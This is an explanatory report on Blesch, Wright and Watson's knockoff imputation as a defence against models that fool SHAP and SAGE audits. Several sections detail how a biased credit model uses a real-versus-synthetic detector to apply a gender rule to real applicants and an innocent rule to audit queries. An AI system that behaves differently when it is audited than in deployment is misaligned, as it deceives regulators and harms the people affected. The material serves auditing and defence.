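# Blesch, Wright and Watson's "Unfooling SHAP and SAGE": knockoff imputation as a defence against manipulated feature attributions

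## How SHAP and SAGE score features, and how a model can deceive them

SHAP and SAGE are methods for explaining how a machine-learning model uses its input features, which are the columns of a data table. For example, a bank's credit model might use an applicant's age, income, gender and existing debts. Both methods give each feature a score, called a *feature attribution*, that measures how much it contributed to the model's output or accuracy. The analyst doesn't need to see inside the model, only to run it many times on altered inputs and compare the outputs. This makes the methods suitable for models that are too complicated to read or whose owners won't share the code.

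Developers use such scores for debugging. Lenders, regulators and customers also want them, partly for legal reasons. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite the "right to explanation" in European data protection law and the notices that American credit law requires when a lender rejects an applicant. If a credit model relies on gender, a feature attribution should show it.

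SHAP and SAGE run a model on altered inputs, many of which describe people who could not exist. A dishonest developer can build a model that recognises such inputs and switches to a harmless rule for them. The scores then describe that rule instead of the one applied to real applicants. As a defence, *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE* (Blesch, Wright and Watson, 2023) proposes making the altered inputs so realistic that the model cannot tell them apart from real ones. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI 2023), held in Lisbon in July 2023. Kristin Blesch wrote it as part of a doctorate in Bremen under Marvin N. Wright, a statistician at the Leibniz Institute for Prevention Research and Epidemiology, and spent six months of that doctorate at King's College London, where David S. Watson works.

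### Sharing out the credit

Both methods rest on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's contribution depends on who else is there. For example, a second electrician adds little when the first is already at work. To work out how much of the profit one employee deserves, the calculation therefore compares the profit with and without her for every possible group of colleagues, and averages the differences.

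With features in place of employees, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all features and $|D|$ is the number of features. $S$ is a *coalition*, a set of participating features, and the sum runs over every coalition that leaves *j* out. The value function $v$ gives the payoff of a coalition, so the bracket on the right is what *j* adds when it joins $S$. The fraction is a weight. If the features join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before *j*. The weights add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of what *j* adds to each coalition.

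Suppose a model has two features, income and age, and the payoff is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.7 with income alone, 0.6 with age alone and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins after age. Each order has a weight of one half, so income scores 0.25. Age adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins after income, so it scores 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the payoff with all features and the payoff with none. They also give equal scores to features that always contribute equally, and zero to a feature that never changes the payoff. Only one way of dividing the credit satisfies these conditions together with a rule about adding games, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

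### What it means to leave a feature out

An employee can stay at home. A feature cannot, since a model that takes four inputs will not run on two. The usual way round this is to keep the coalition's features at their real values, fill in the rest with values from somewhere else, and average the model's output over many such fillings:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

In the formula, $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the real values of the features in the coalition, and $X_{\bar S}$ is the *out-of-coalition* features, whose values come from a reference distribution $R$. Statisticians call filling in these values *imputation*. The formula doesn't specify $R$, and the choice of $R$ determines whether a model can be designed to produce misleading scores.

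*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this to a single prediction. With no features in the coalition, $v$ is the model's average output, the best guess for a person we know nothing about. When the coalition includes every feature, $v$ is the model's output for the actual person. The SHAP values divide the difference between these two numbers among the features.

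SAGE comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, and the payoff in it is predictive performance over a whole dataset. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the true outcome $Y$, and the value of a coalition is the amount by which its features lower the average loss:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

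The first term is the loss from predicting the model's average output for everybody. The second is the loss when the model has the real values of the features in $S$ and imputed values for the others. A feature that changes the model's outputs without making them more accurate can therefore have large SHAP values and a SAGE value near zero. Computing SHAP values for the loss on each row, instead of for the output, and averaging them over the data also gives SAGE values. Covert and colleagues found that their direct method gets the same values with a hundred to ten thousand times fewer runs of the model.

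The choice between SHAP and SAGE depends on the question. Blesch (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Generative Modeling with Mixed Tabular Data*, gives the example of a lender that scores applicants by algorithm. A customer who wants to know why she did or didn't get her loan needs a local explanation of her own case, such as SHAP. A regulator who suspects systematic use of a discriminatory feature can learn more from a global explanation, such as SAGE.

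### Impossible applicants

There are two main choices for the reference distribution. *Conditional imputation* draws the missing values from their distribution among people who share the known values. If the applicant is 22, for example, it draws her years of employment from the distribution among 22-year-olds. *Marginal imputation* ignores the known values and draws from the whole population, typically by copying the missing columns from another row of the data. The two methods give the same distribution only when the known features carry no information about the missing ones, which is rare in real tables.

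Three rows of an invented credit table show the trouble.

| | Age | Years in employment | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicant, whose score needs explaining | 22 | 2 | €1,900 |
| Another real applicant | 57 | 35 | €4,300 |
| Imputed row: age from the first, the rest from the second | **22** | **35** | €4,300 |

The last row is impossible, because the person in it would have started work thirteen years before she was born. Each value is unremarkable on its own, and the 35 years of employment fit the income because both came from the same donor, but they don't fit her age. Researchers call such a point *off-manifold*. The manifold is the comparatively thin region, among all conceivable combinations of values, where real data lie.

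Both methods produce rows like this in ordinary use, although their inventors defined them with the conditional distribution. To make SHAP manageable to compute, Lundberg and Lee assumed that features are independent, which turns conditional imputation into marginal imputation. Covert and colleagues made the same assumption for SAGE. In an appendix, they concede that it can produce off-manifold combinations, call this undesirable and encourage work that would remove the need for the assumption.

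Conditional imputation requires a separate distribution for every coalition of features, and twenty features form more than a million coalitions. Averaging over matching people in the data also soon fails. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the table will have exactly that height, so the average may rest on a handful of rows, or only on the person under study.

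Besides being convenient, marginal imputation can show which of several correlated features the model actually uses, because it treats them separately. Conditional imputation spreads credit among them. Chen and colleagues cite a model for predicting mortality that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Crediting an unused feature would frustrate a developer looking for a bug, but an auditor looking for discrimination by proxy might want it.

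Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, arguing that off-manifold values can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes. The second danger is more pressing when the model's owner has a motive to hide something.

### The bank and the fairness audit

Blesch and colleagues explain the deception with a hypothetical bank that wants to use gender in deciding who gets credit. In its country, every credit model must first pass a fairness audit, in which officials compute the model's SHAP values. If a sensitive feature such as gender receives a high score, the bank cannot legally deploy the model.

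So the bank submits a model with three parts. One is the discriminatory rule, $f$, which decides by gender. Another is an innocent rule, $\psi$, which looks only at the loan rate as a percentage of the applicant's income. The third is a *detector*, $\omega$, a classifier that separates real rows from synthetic ones and so determines which rule applies:

$$\alpha(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \omega \text{ classifies } x \text{ as real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

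The combination $\alpha$ is the *adversarial model*. It applies the discriminatory rule to real customers. Most of the rows that SHAP generates describe impossible people like the 22-year-old above, and the model applies the innocent rule to those.

Suppose the detector never errs. Every coalition short of the full set yields rows with imputed values, so its payoff comes from the innocent rule. Only $v(D)$, the output for the applicant's own unaltered row, comes from the discriminatory rule. Because the innocent rule ignores gender, adding gender to a coalition can change the payoff only when it completes the full set, and the Shapley formula gives that comparison a weight of just $1/|D|$. Every other feature that the innocent rule ignores gets the same credit when it completes the full set, so gender doesn't stand out among them. With twenty features and outputs of 1 for a good customer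 and −1 for a bad one, each of these features gets at most 2/20, or 0.1. Nearly all the remaining credit goes to the loan rate.

Real detectors make mistakes. A row with only one imputed value may look ordinary, and the model then applies the discriminatory rule to a query for which the bank wanted it to use the innocent one. How often this happens depends on the data and the detector.

SAGE is vulnerable to the same trick, since it relies on the same kind of imputed rows and differs only in what it computes from the model's outputs. Researchers had discussed the trick mostly for local explanations, but Blesch and colleagues stress that it also works on global ones. Covert and colleagues had themselves warned, in a closing note on broader impact, that someone might use explanation tools adversarially to win approval for bad practices.

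### The original experiments

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of hiding a biased model behind a detector. LIME, an older method related to SHAP, adds random noise to copies of one data point, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. To see how easily such copies can be distinguished from real data, Slack and colleagues first mixed them with real rows and reduced the combined data to two dimensions using principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising many columns in a few. Even in two dimensions, the copies had a clearly different distribution from the real rows.

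Slack and colleagues then tried the deception on three public datasets. COMPAS holds criminal histories and risk scores for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used only the sensitive feature. For German Credit, the innocent rule used the loan rate as a share of income, as in the bank story. For the other two datasets, it used one or two artificial features with no correlation to race. They built the models on 90% of each dataset and counted how often SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first in the remaining 10%.

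| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Top SHAP rank moved off it (one innocent feature) | The same with two innocent features | Adversarial model agreed with biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | White share of the population | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| COMPAS | Race | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| German Credit | Gender | 85% | not tried | 80% |

The attack worked less well with two innocent features than with one. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature carries most of the information, the credit is spread over several features, and some of it goes to race. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP. With LIME, a single innocent feature displaced the sensitive one from the top rank in every test case for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime,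 and in 91% of cases for German Credit.

These results are strong, though a little weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. By the paper's own count, SHAP still ranked the sensitive feature first for about one defendant in six, although the introduction states that neither method flagged it as important for any test instance. The German figures also come from a test set of only about a hundred applicants.

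The last column shows how often the adversarial model gave the same answer as the biased rule. They disagreed on a quarter of the held-out communities, because the detector mistook a real row for a synthetic one and the innocent rule decided the case. A bank using such a model would discriminate less often than it intended. When the attack targeted LIME instead, agreement was 100% on all three datasets.

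Slack and colleagues call this agreement "fidelity". Blesch and colleagues use the word for the share of real rows that the detector recognises as real, so the two numbers are not comparable. If the detector fails to recognise a real applicant whom both rules would accept, the mistake lowers Blesch and colleagues' fidelity but does not affect the agreement. If the two rules give the same answer half the time, whether or not the detector errs, a detector that recognises only 60% of real rows would still produce 80% agreement. From here on, fidelity means the share of real rows recognised as real.

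Slack and colleagues found that an auditor could not prevent the deception by switching to any of the other SHAP settings they tested. SHAP commonly draws its imputed values from a short summary of the data, in their case the centres of ten clusters of similar rows. They prepared the adversarial model for ten clusters, but the deception worked equally well when they ran SHAP with five or fifteen. It worked even better when they replaced all the missing values with zeros, presumably because a row full of zeros is easier to detect.

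The quality of the detector did make a difference. On the COMPAS data, Slack and colleagues built many detectors of varying accuracy and recorded how often race came out as the most important feature with each. They graded the detectors by F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of the cases it should catch that it does catch. With poor detectors the deception failed, and both LIME and SHAP ranked race first. LIME kept doing so until the F1 score approached 0.8, then race's share of first places dropped sharply. With SHAP, that share began to fall at about 0.45, but slowly, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

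In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found almost the same pattern, with a sharp break for LIME above 0.75 and a gradual decline for SHAP from about 0.5. They largely used the original code, so their result shows that the finding reproduces but is weaker evidence that it would hold on other data.

Because of the slow decline, a defence for SHAP that only turns an excellent detector into a middling one would leave part of the deception in place. The imputed rows have to resemble real ones so closely that the detector can barely tell them apart. Conditional imputation would achieve this if someone could supply the million or so distributions it requires. Blesch and colleagues use a more practical source of realistic rows: knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that statisticians had devised for a different purpose.

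## Filling in missing features with knockoffs

Statisticians devised knockoffs to pick out the few variables that matter from a long list of candidates. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, used them to look for genetic variants linked to Crohn's disease. For each real variable, the statistician makes a synthetic version, called a knockoff, without looking at who has the disease. The method selects a real variable only if it predicts the disease clearly better than its knockoff does. This comparison is fair only if the knockoffs otherwise behave just like the originals, so the method needs a strict definition of a good knockoff. That definition also rules out impossible applicants like the 22-year-old with 35 years of employment.

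### The two conditions

Let $X$ be the features of a randomly chosen real row and $\tilde X$ their knockoffs. The first condition is about swapping:

$$(X,\tilde X)_{\text{swap}(A)}\overset{d}{=}(X,\tilde X)\quad\text{for every set of features } A$$

The operation swap(*A*) exchanges each feature in *A* with its own knockoff, and the sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose the three features are age, years in employment (*emp*) and income (*inc*). Swapping the last two gives

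$$(\text{age},\,\widetilde{\text{emp}},\,\widetilde{\text{inc}},\;\widetilde{\text{age}},\,\text{emp},\,\text{inc})\overset{d}{=}(\text{age},\,\text{emp},\,\text{inc},\;\widetilde{\text{age}},\,\widetilde{\text{emp}},\,\widetilde{\text{inc}})$$

The second condition is that the knockoffs add no information about the outcome $Y$ given the real features. This holds if the procedure that generates the knockoffs does not use $Y$.

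Drawing new people from the population or shuffling the rows of the table isn't enough to meet the swap condition, as Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) point out in *Deep Knockoffs*. A person's knockoff employment has to fit both her knockoff age and her real one, but employment taken from someone else is only sure to fit that person's age.

### Why the detector can only guess

Suppose SHAP keeps an applicant's age and imputes her employment and income with knockoffs. The imputed row $(\text{age},\,\widetilde{\text{emp}},\,\widetilde{\text{inc}})$ is the first half of the left-hand side above, and the first half of the right-hand side is a real row. If the two sides have the same distribution, so do their first halves, which means an imputed row has the same distribution as a real one. The condition covers every set *A*, so the same argument works for every coalition.

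If the bank's detector classifies 30% of the imputed rows as synthetic, it must also classify 30% of real customers as synthetic, because the two groups have the same distribution. The bank can raise or lower that percentage only for both groups at once. This is true of any rule that classifies one row at a time, so a more sophisticated classifier doesn't help.

The second condition doesn't matter here, because the detector isn't given the outcome. It matters for SAGE, which compares the model's predictions with the outcome. The first condition is stricter than imputation requires. Blesch notes in a footnote to the dissertation that it would be enough for the imputed features to have the right distribution given the kept ones. The stricter condition makes it possible to prepare the knockoffs in advance.

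### From knockoffs to SHAP values

Blesch and colleagues' procedure for SHAP (their Algorithm 1) first fits a knockoff sampler to the table of features. The sampler then draws several complete knockoff rows for the applicant under study (ten in their experiments). For each row, the algorithm applies the Shapley formula as usual, except that it takes every out-of-coalition value from the knockoff row. A feature's final score is the average of its scores across the knockoff rows.

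A single knockoff row can fill in the missing features for every coalition. When the coalition is age alone, the algorithm takes employment and income from the knockoff row. When it is age and income, the algorithm takes only employment. The swap condition guarantees that each of these mixtures is realistic. An ordinary conditional draw has no such guarantee when it is reused for another coalition. An employment history drawn for a typical 22-year-old fits the applicant's age, but it may not fit her actual income, which the coalition of age and income keeps. Conditional imputation therefore needs a different distribution for each coalition.

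Knockoffs reduce the number of distributions needed, but not the number of times the model has to run. With twenty features and ten knockoff rows, an exact calculation still takes more than ten million model runs for one applicant, so in practice an auditor would sample the coalitions.

Newer methods have also reduced the advantage. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, use a tree-based model that learns the distribution of a whole table once and can then supply any conditional distribution without refitting. They note that the swap condition may be "overly strict" for some tasks. The software package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which Wright also co-authored, offers conditional SAGE with three kinds of sampler, including these forests, but restricts its knockoff sampler to a different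 importance score.

### Three ways to make knockoffs

Blesch and colleagues leave the choice of sampler to the user and work with three:

- **Gaussian knockoffs**, from *Panning for Gold*, treat the features as jointly normal, estimate their means and covariances, and draw the knockoffs from an explicit formula.
- **Sequential knockoffs**, which Kormaksson, Kelly and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sequential knockoffs for continuous and categorical predictors*, go through the table one feature at a time, predict each feature from the other real features and the knockoffs made so far, and draw a random value around the prediction.
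- **Deep knockoffs**, from Romano and colleagues, come from a neural network trained to make the data look the same before and after a swap.

On real data, all three methods only approximate the conditions, and the argument about the detector is only as good as the approximation. For example, the sequential method uses linear regressions and normal noise for numerical columns, so it can generate 2.37 years of employment even if a bank records only whole years. A detector could recognise that value as a knockoff unless someone rounded it. Kormaksson and colleagues tested how well their sampler limits false discoveries, which doesn't show whether a classifier can spot its output.

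### What the knockoffs give away

Knockoffs also have a cost that better samplers cannot remove. The sampler makes each knockoff from all of the applicant's real values, including those that SHAP means to treat as unknown. The value of a coalition is then

$$v_{\text{ko}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(\tilde X_{\bar S}\mid x_S,\,x_{\bar S})}\bigl[f(x_S,\tilde X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where conditional imputation would have only $x_S$ behind the bar. Suppose again that the coalition is age alone. The imputed employment should reflect only the fact that the applicant is 22, but the sampler has also used her real income and her real employment history. Blesch and colleagues call this information leakage. The imputed values spread too narrowly, and they stay too close to the truth that they are supposed to conceal.

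The rows can still be undetectable. A detector that receives one row at a time can only check whether the knockoffs of all 22-year-olds, taken together, have the same spread as real 22-year-olds, and they do. But the SHAP values of one particular 22-year-old depend on her own knockoffs, which do not have that spread.

Blesch's dissertation mentions the extreme case of using an exact copy of the data as knockoffs. The copy satisfies both conditions, since swapping a feature with its copy changes nothing, but it yields no valuable insights. In Algorithm 1, every imputed row would be the applicant's own row, so the model would give the same output for every coalition. No detector could tell these rows from real ones, but any model would appear unbiased because every feature would score zero.

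Designers therefore try to make each knockoff as different from its original as the swap condition allows. How different it can be depends on the correlations in the data.

### A worked example with two features

In an example invented for this report, two features each have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation $r$ is zero or positive. The model is $f(x)=x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. The row to explain is (1, 1).

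With marginal imputation, the model's average output is 0 when $x_1$ is missing and 1 when it is present, whether or not $x_2$ is missing, so the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. With conditional imputation, knowing that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to $r$. Adding $x_2$ first therefore raises the expected output by $r$, while adding it second changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of $1-r/2$ for $x_1$ and $r/2$ for $x_2$.

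Gaussian knockoffs involve a number $s$ that controls how much a knockoff may differ from its original. The correlation between the two is $1-s$, so $s=0$ gives an exact copy. The standard choice here is $s=\min(1,\,2(1-r))$, because a larger value would either be impossible or make the knockoff negatively correlated with its original. The formula in *Panning for Gold* then gives the average knockoff of the first feature:

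$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde X_1\mid x_1,x_2]=x_1-\frac{s\,(x_1-r x_2)}{1-r^2}$$

For the row (1, 1), this is $1-s/(1+r)$. Restoring the real value of $x_1$ therefore raises the output by $s/(1+r)$, which is the score of $x_1$. The second feature scores 0.

| Correlation | Marginal imputation | Conditional imputation | Knockoff imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.67, 0 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.105, 0 |
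| 0.99 | 1, 0 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.01, 0 |

Each cell gives the first feature's score, then the second's. The model depends only on the first feature, but with a correlation of 0.99 that feature's knockoff score is a hundredth of its marginal score. The baseline includes the rest, because knockoff values compare the model's output for the applicant with its average output for her own knockoffs, which are already close to her, instead of with its average for the population.

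Blesch and colleagues expect knockoff imputation to produce attributions "of lower magnitude" in general, and they compare the effect to regularisation, which deliberately shrinks estimates to make them more stable. The example supports this only in part. Across all rows, the first feature's score has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, compared with 1 under marginal imputation. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.46, well below the marginal value, but at 0.5 it is 1.15, so knockoff scores are typically larger. The two standard deviations are equal at a correlation of 0.6. For the row (1, −1) at a correlation of 0.5, the knockoff score is 2, twice the marginal one, because the knockoff of $x_1$ follows the real $x_2$ and averages −1.

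Shrinkage is likely to be worse in tables with many features. *Panning for Gold* warns that the simplest Gaussian construction, which uses one $s$ for all features, then usually makes knockoffs nearly indistinguishable from the originals. An alternative chooses a separate $s$ for each feature, which can make the knockoffs differ more from the originals but takes more computation. It would not help in the two-feature example because it gives the same $s$ there.

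### Does an unused feature deserve credit?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether Shapley values should give credit to a feature that the model never reads. In the middle column of the table, conditional imputation gives such a feature 45% of the credit at a correlation of 0.9. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither answer is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the world.

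Their example in favour of marginal imputation is a loan model trained on LendingClub data. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them one after another to the population average, as if the applicant were trying to improve her chances. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because changing a feature the model doesn't use has no effect. The test somewhat favours marginal scores, because it changes features separately, as marginal imputation does.

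For the opposite case, they took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one variable from a group of correlated ones and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to informative genes that the lasso had dropped, which is what a biologist would want when deciding which genes to test next.

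An auditor has reasons to want both marginal and conditional scores. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye and colleagues point out that if the other features determine gender, a developer can replace gender in the model's formula with an expression in those features. The new model makes the same decisions about real people, but its marginal score for gender is zero. To test this, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second model agreed with the first on 98.5% of the data. Sex lost all its marginal importance, but the conditional scores were similar for both models. On this view, a feature's score should reflect the information it carries, whether or not it appears in the formula.

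Like marginal imputation, knockoff imputation gives an unused feature a SHAP value of exactly zero, because restoring a value the model doesn't use cannot change the output. Like conditional imputation, it runs the model only on realistic rows. On those rows, the models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ become harder to tell apart as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 1 they are effectively the same model, so any method confined to realistic rows has to give them the same explanation. Conditional imputation splits the credit equally between the two features, while knockoff imputation gives both zero. The shrinkage in the table therefore comes from combining realistic rows with zero credit for unused features, and a better sampler would not remove it.

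Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional imputation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that users should report those assumptions with the scores. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal imputation by default. The same paper treats conditional imputation as the relevant choice for finding which features carry information about the prediction.

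### The version for SAGE

For SAGE, Blesch and colleagues adapt an existing sampling method in their Algorithm 2. It picks a random row and a random order of the features, and starts with the loss from predicting the model's average output. It then restores the features to their real values one at a time. At each step, it fills in the remaining features with knockoffs, averages the model's outputs over several draws, computes the loss again, and credits any fall in the loss to the feature just restored. Averaging these credits over many rows and orders gives the SAGE values.

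The algorithm's starting point suits marginal imputation, where a row with no real values contains no information about the person. But a row made entirely of knockoffs contains leaked information. As printed, the algorithm never measures the loss for such a row, so it credits whichever feature comes first with the leaked information as well as that feature's own.

Suppose in the two-feature example that the outcome equals $x_1$, the loss is squared error and the correlation is 0.9. Predicting the average gives a loss of 1. Restoring the unused second feature and replacing the first with the average of many knockoffs reduces the loss to 0.21, so the second feature receives 0.79 when it comes first. Averaged over both orders, the SAGE values are 0.61 and 0.39. If the algorithm started from the all-knockoff row, they would be 0.21 and 0.

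Every feature comes first equally often, so in expectation the leaked information adds the same amount to each score and leaves the ranking unchanged. This amount is negative at a correlation of 0.5, where the knockoffs predict the outcome worse than the plain average does and the two SAGE values are 1.17 and −0.17. An auditor can therefore still compare features, but cannot conclude from a SAGE value of 0.39 that the model uses the feature.

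## The tests on credit data and simulated data

Blesch and colleagues tested knockoff imputation for SHAP on a real credit dataset and for SAGE on simulated data, comparing it with marginal imputation in both cases. In an appendix, they repeated the credit test with a detector trained on knockoffs. They judged the results by rank, since a sensitive feature should come first if the model bases its decisions on it.

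### Gender in the German Credit data

In the credit test, the dishonest bank's discriminatory rule uses gender and its innocent rule uses the loan rate. The detector is a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. Blesch and colleagues trained it to separate real data from synthetic data, following Slack and colleagues' method. They used the training rows as the real data and made the synthetic data by replacing some values in each row with those of one of ten cluster centres.

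They then ran SHAP twice on the same adversarial model for each of 99 test applicants. One run filled in missing features from the ten cluster centres, and the loan rate came out as the most important feature, so the deception worked. The other run used ten sequential knockoffs per applicant, and gender came out as the most important feature for most applicants. The text gives no percentage, and the shares appear only in a bar chart.

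The detector recognised every real applicant (a fidelity of 1), so the bank would have applied the gender rule to all of them. This attack is stronger than the original, in which Slack and colleagues found that the adversarial model agreed with the biased rule for only 80% of German applicants. Blesch and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

They also don't explain why gender failed to come first for some applicants. The detector may have recognised some of the imputed rows, or there may have been ties. Suppose the detector classifies every imputed row as real, so the model outputs 1 for men and −1 for women. A man's gender then gets credit only from those of his ten knockoffs that are women. If a knockoff has the same gender as the original nine times out of ten, gender scores 0.2 on average for men. But for about 35% of applicants, all ten knockoffs have the applicant's own gender,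 and every feature scores zero, so gender ties with the rest. If the knockoff's gender were unrelated to the real one, this would happen to only about 2% of men and almost no women, because 69% of the applicants in the data are men.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, point out that a handful of cases in which the deception fails would be enough to raise the alarm, so an auditor need not catch it for every applicant. By that standard, though, ordinary SHAP might have caught the bank in the original study, where it still ranked gender first for 15% of German applicants.

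The two SHAP runs differ in at least two ways. Knockoffs are consistent with the values that SHAP keeps, while cluster centres often aren't. There are also only ten cluster centres, so a forest could memorise their values and recognise an imputed row from those alone. Another run that copied missing values from randomly chosen real applicants would have separated the two effects.

### Why correlation helps the deceiver

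For SAGE, Blesch and colleagues simulated data to control how strongly the features are correlated. Each dataset has 1,000 rows and four normally distributed features. Every pair of features has the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.9. The outcome is the sum of the four features plus noise, and the noise accounts for half of the outcome's variance. All four features therefore predict the outcome equally well, so any consistent difference in their SAGE ranks must come from the model.

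One feature represents gender and another the loan rate. Blesch and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times and computed SAGE values with ten cluster centres and with ten Gaussian knockoffs per row. With the cluster centres, the deception succeeded at correlations of 0.5 and above. At 0.5, the detector recognised 88% of real rows, so the innocent rule would have determined the output for the other 12%. Knockoffs exposed the sensitive feature at every correlation.

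Correlation helps the deceiver because it narrows the region where real rows lie. If two features are independent, swapping in another person's value for one of them gives a row as ordinary as any real row, so the detector cannot distinguish it from a real one. If the features are strongly correlated, their values in a real row are usually close together, and another person's value often breaks that pattern.

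The table below, calculated for this report, shows the size of the effect for two standard normal features. A mixed row has one feature copied from another row chosen at random. The right-hand column shows how many mixed rows have a difference between the two features outside the range that contains this difference in 95% of real rows.

| Correlation | Real rows outside the range | Mixed rows outside the range |
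|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 54% |

At low correlations the deception failed even with marginal imputation, so knockoffs made a difference only from 0.5 upwards. Auditors can't rely on 0.5 as a general safety limit, because the deception may work at lower correlations when there are more features. Four features form six pairs in which a detector can look for broken patterns, but 25 features form 300, and the detector can combine weak clues from many pairs.

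A better detector might also lower the limit. In the dissertation, Blesch suggests one from a method called adversarial random forests. The method trains a forest to separate real rows from synthetic ones, uses the forest to generate more realistic rows, and repeats this until the forest can no longer separate the two. The bank could then use the trained forest as its detector. Blesch thinks this might make the attack work on weakly correlated data, though not against realistic imputed rows.

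The simulation is about the easiest test for knockoffs, because the features were normally distributed, as the Gaussian sampler assumes. Real tables contain categories, rounded numbers and skewed incomes. The results across correlations are also average ranks over the 500 repetitions, so they don't show how often a single audit would have gone wrong.

The simulation was more demanding when the correlation between features was 0.9, because the standard construction then gives each knockoff a correlation of 0.8 with its original. The scores depend on small differences between the two, but the sensitive feature still ranked first.

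### A detector trained on knockoffs

The detector in the credit test had learned to recognise cluster centres. Its training data contained no knockoffs, so its failure to spot them might show only that they were unfamiliar. A real bank that knew the auditor's method could generate knockoffs from its own customer data and train the detector on those.

Blesch and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they train new detectors on rows with knockoff values. This is the fairer test of the defence, and their only experiment that checks whether a forest can exploit the flaws of sequential knockoffs on real data.

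If the knockoffs are good enough, such a detector cannot tell them from real data, and its output depends on how the bank sets it up. Blesch and colleagues varied the number of trees in the forest and the number of synthetic rows in the training data. The number of rows matters because, when nothing distinguishes real rows from synthetic ones, the forest makes the fewest mistakes by classifying every row as whichever kind is more common. With nine synthetic rows for every real one, that means classifying everything as synthetic.

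The results show the trade-off the theory predicts. When the detector readily classified rows as synthetic, the loan rate rose in the SHAP rankings and gender was better hidden. But fidelity dropped "drastically", so the bank would have applied the innocent rule to many real applicants too. Fidelity stayed high when the detector classified rows as synthetic less readily, but SHAP then showed gender to be highly important.

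Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja had earlier found a related pattern on the COMPAS data, using other generators of realistic rows. They varied how certain the detector had to be that a row was real before the model applied its discriminatory rule. When they required more certainty, race ranked first in the explanations for fewer defendants, though still for enough to warn a regulator.

Blesch and colleagues conclude that a bank can pass an audit with knockoff-imputed SHAP only by using a fair model. This goes too far, because a partly discriminatory model might also pass. If the bank's detector has a fidelity of 40%, gender decides four applications in ten and the loan rate decides the other six. The loan rate would probably come first in most rankings, so the bank might pass an audit that checks only the top-ranked feature. The scores would be correct, since the loan rate does decide most cases,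 but the bank would still be discriminating on a large scale.

Blesch and colleagues also didn't report in the appendix how accurately the retrained detectors classified knockoff rows. That accuracy matters because in Slack and colleagues' experiments SHAP recovered only gradually as the detector got worse. A detector that does somewhat better than guessing might hide gender for some applicants with little loss of fidelity. Blesch and colleagues didn't report a retrained detector for SAGE either.

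### The missing datasets and comparisons

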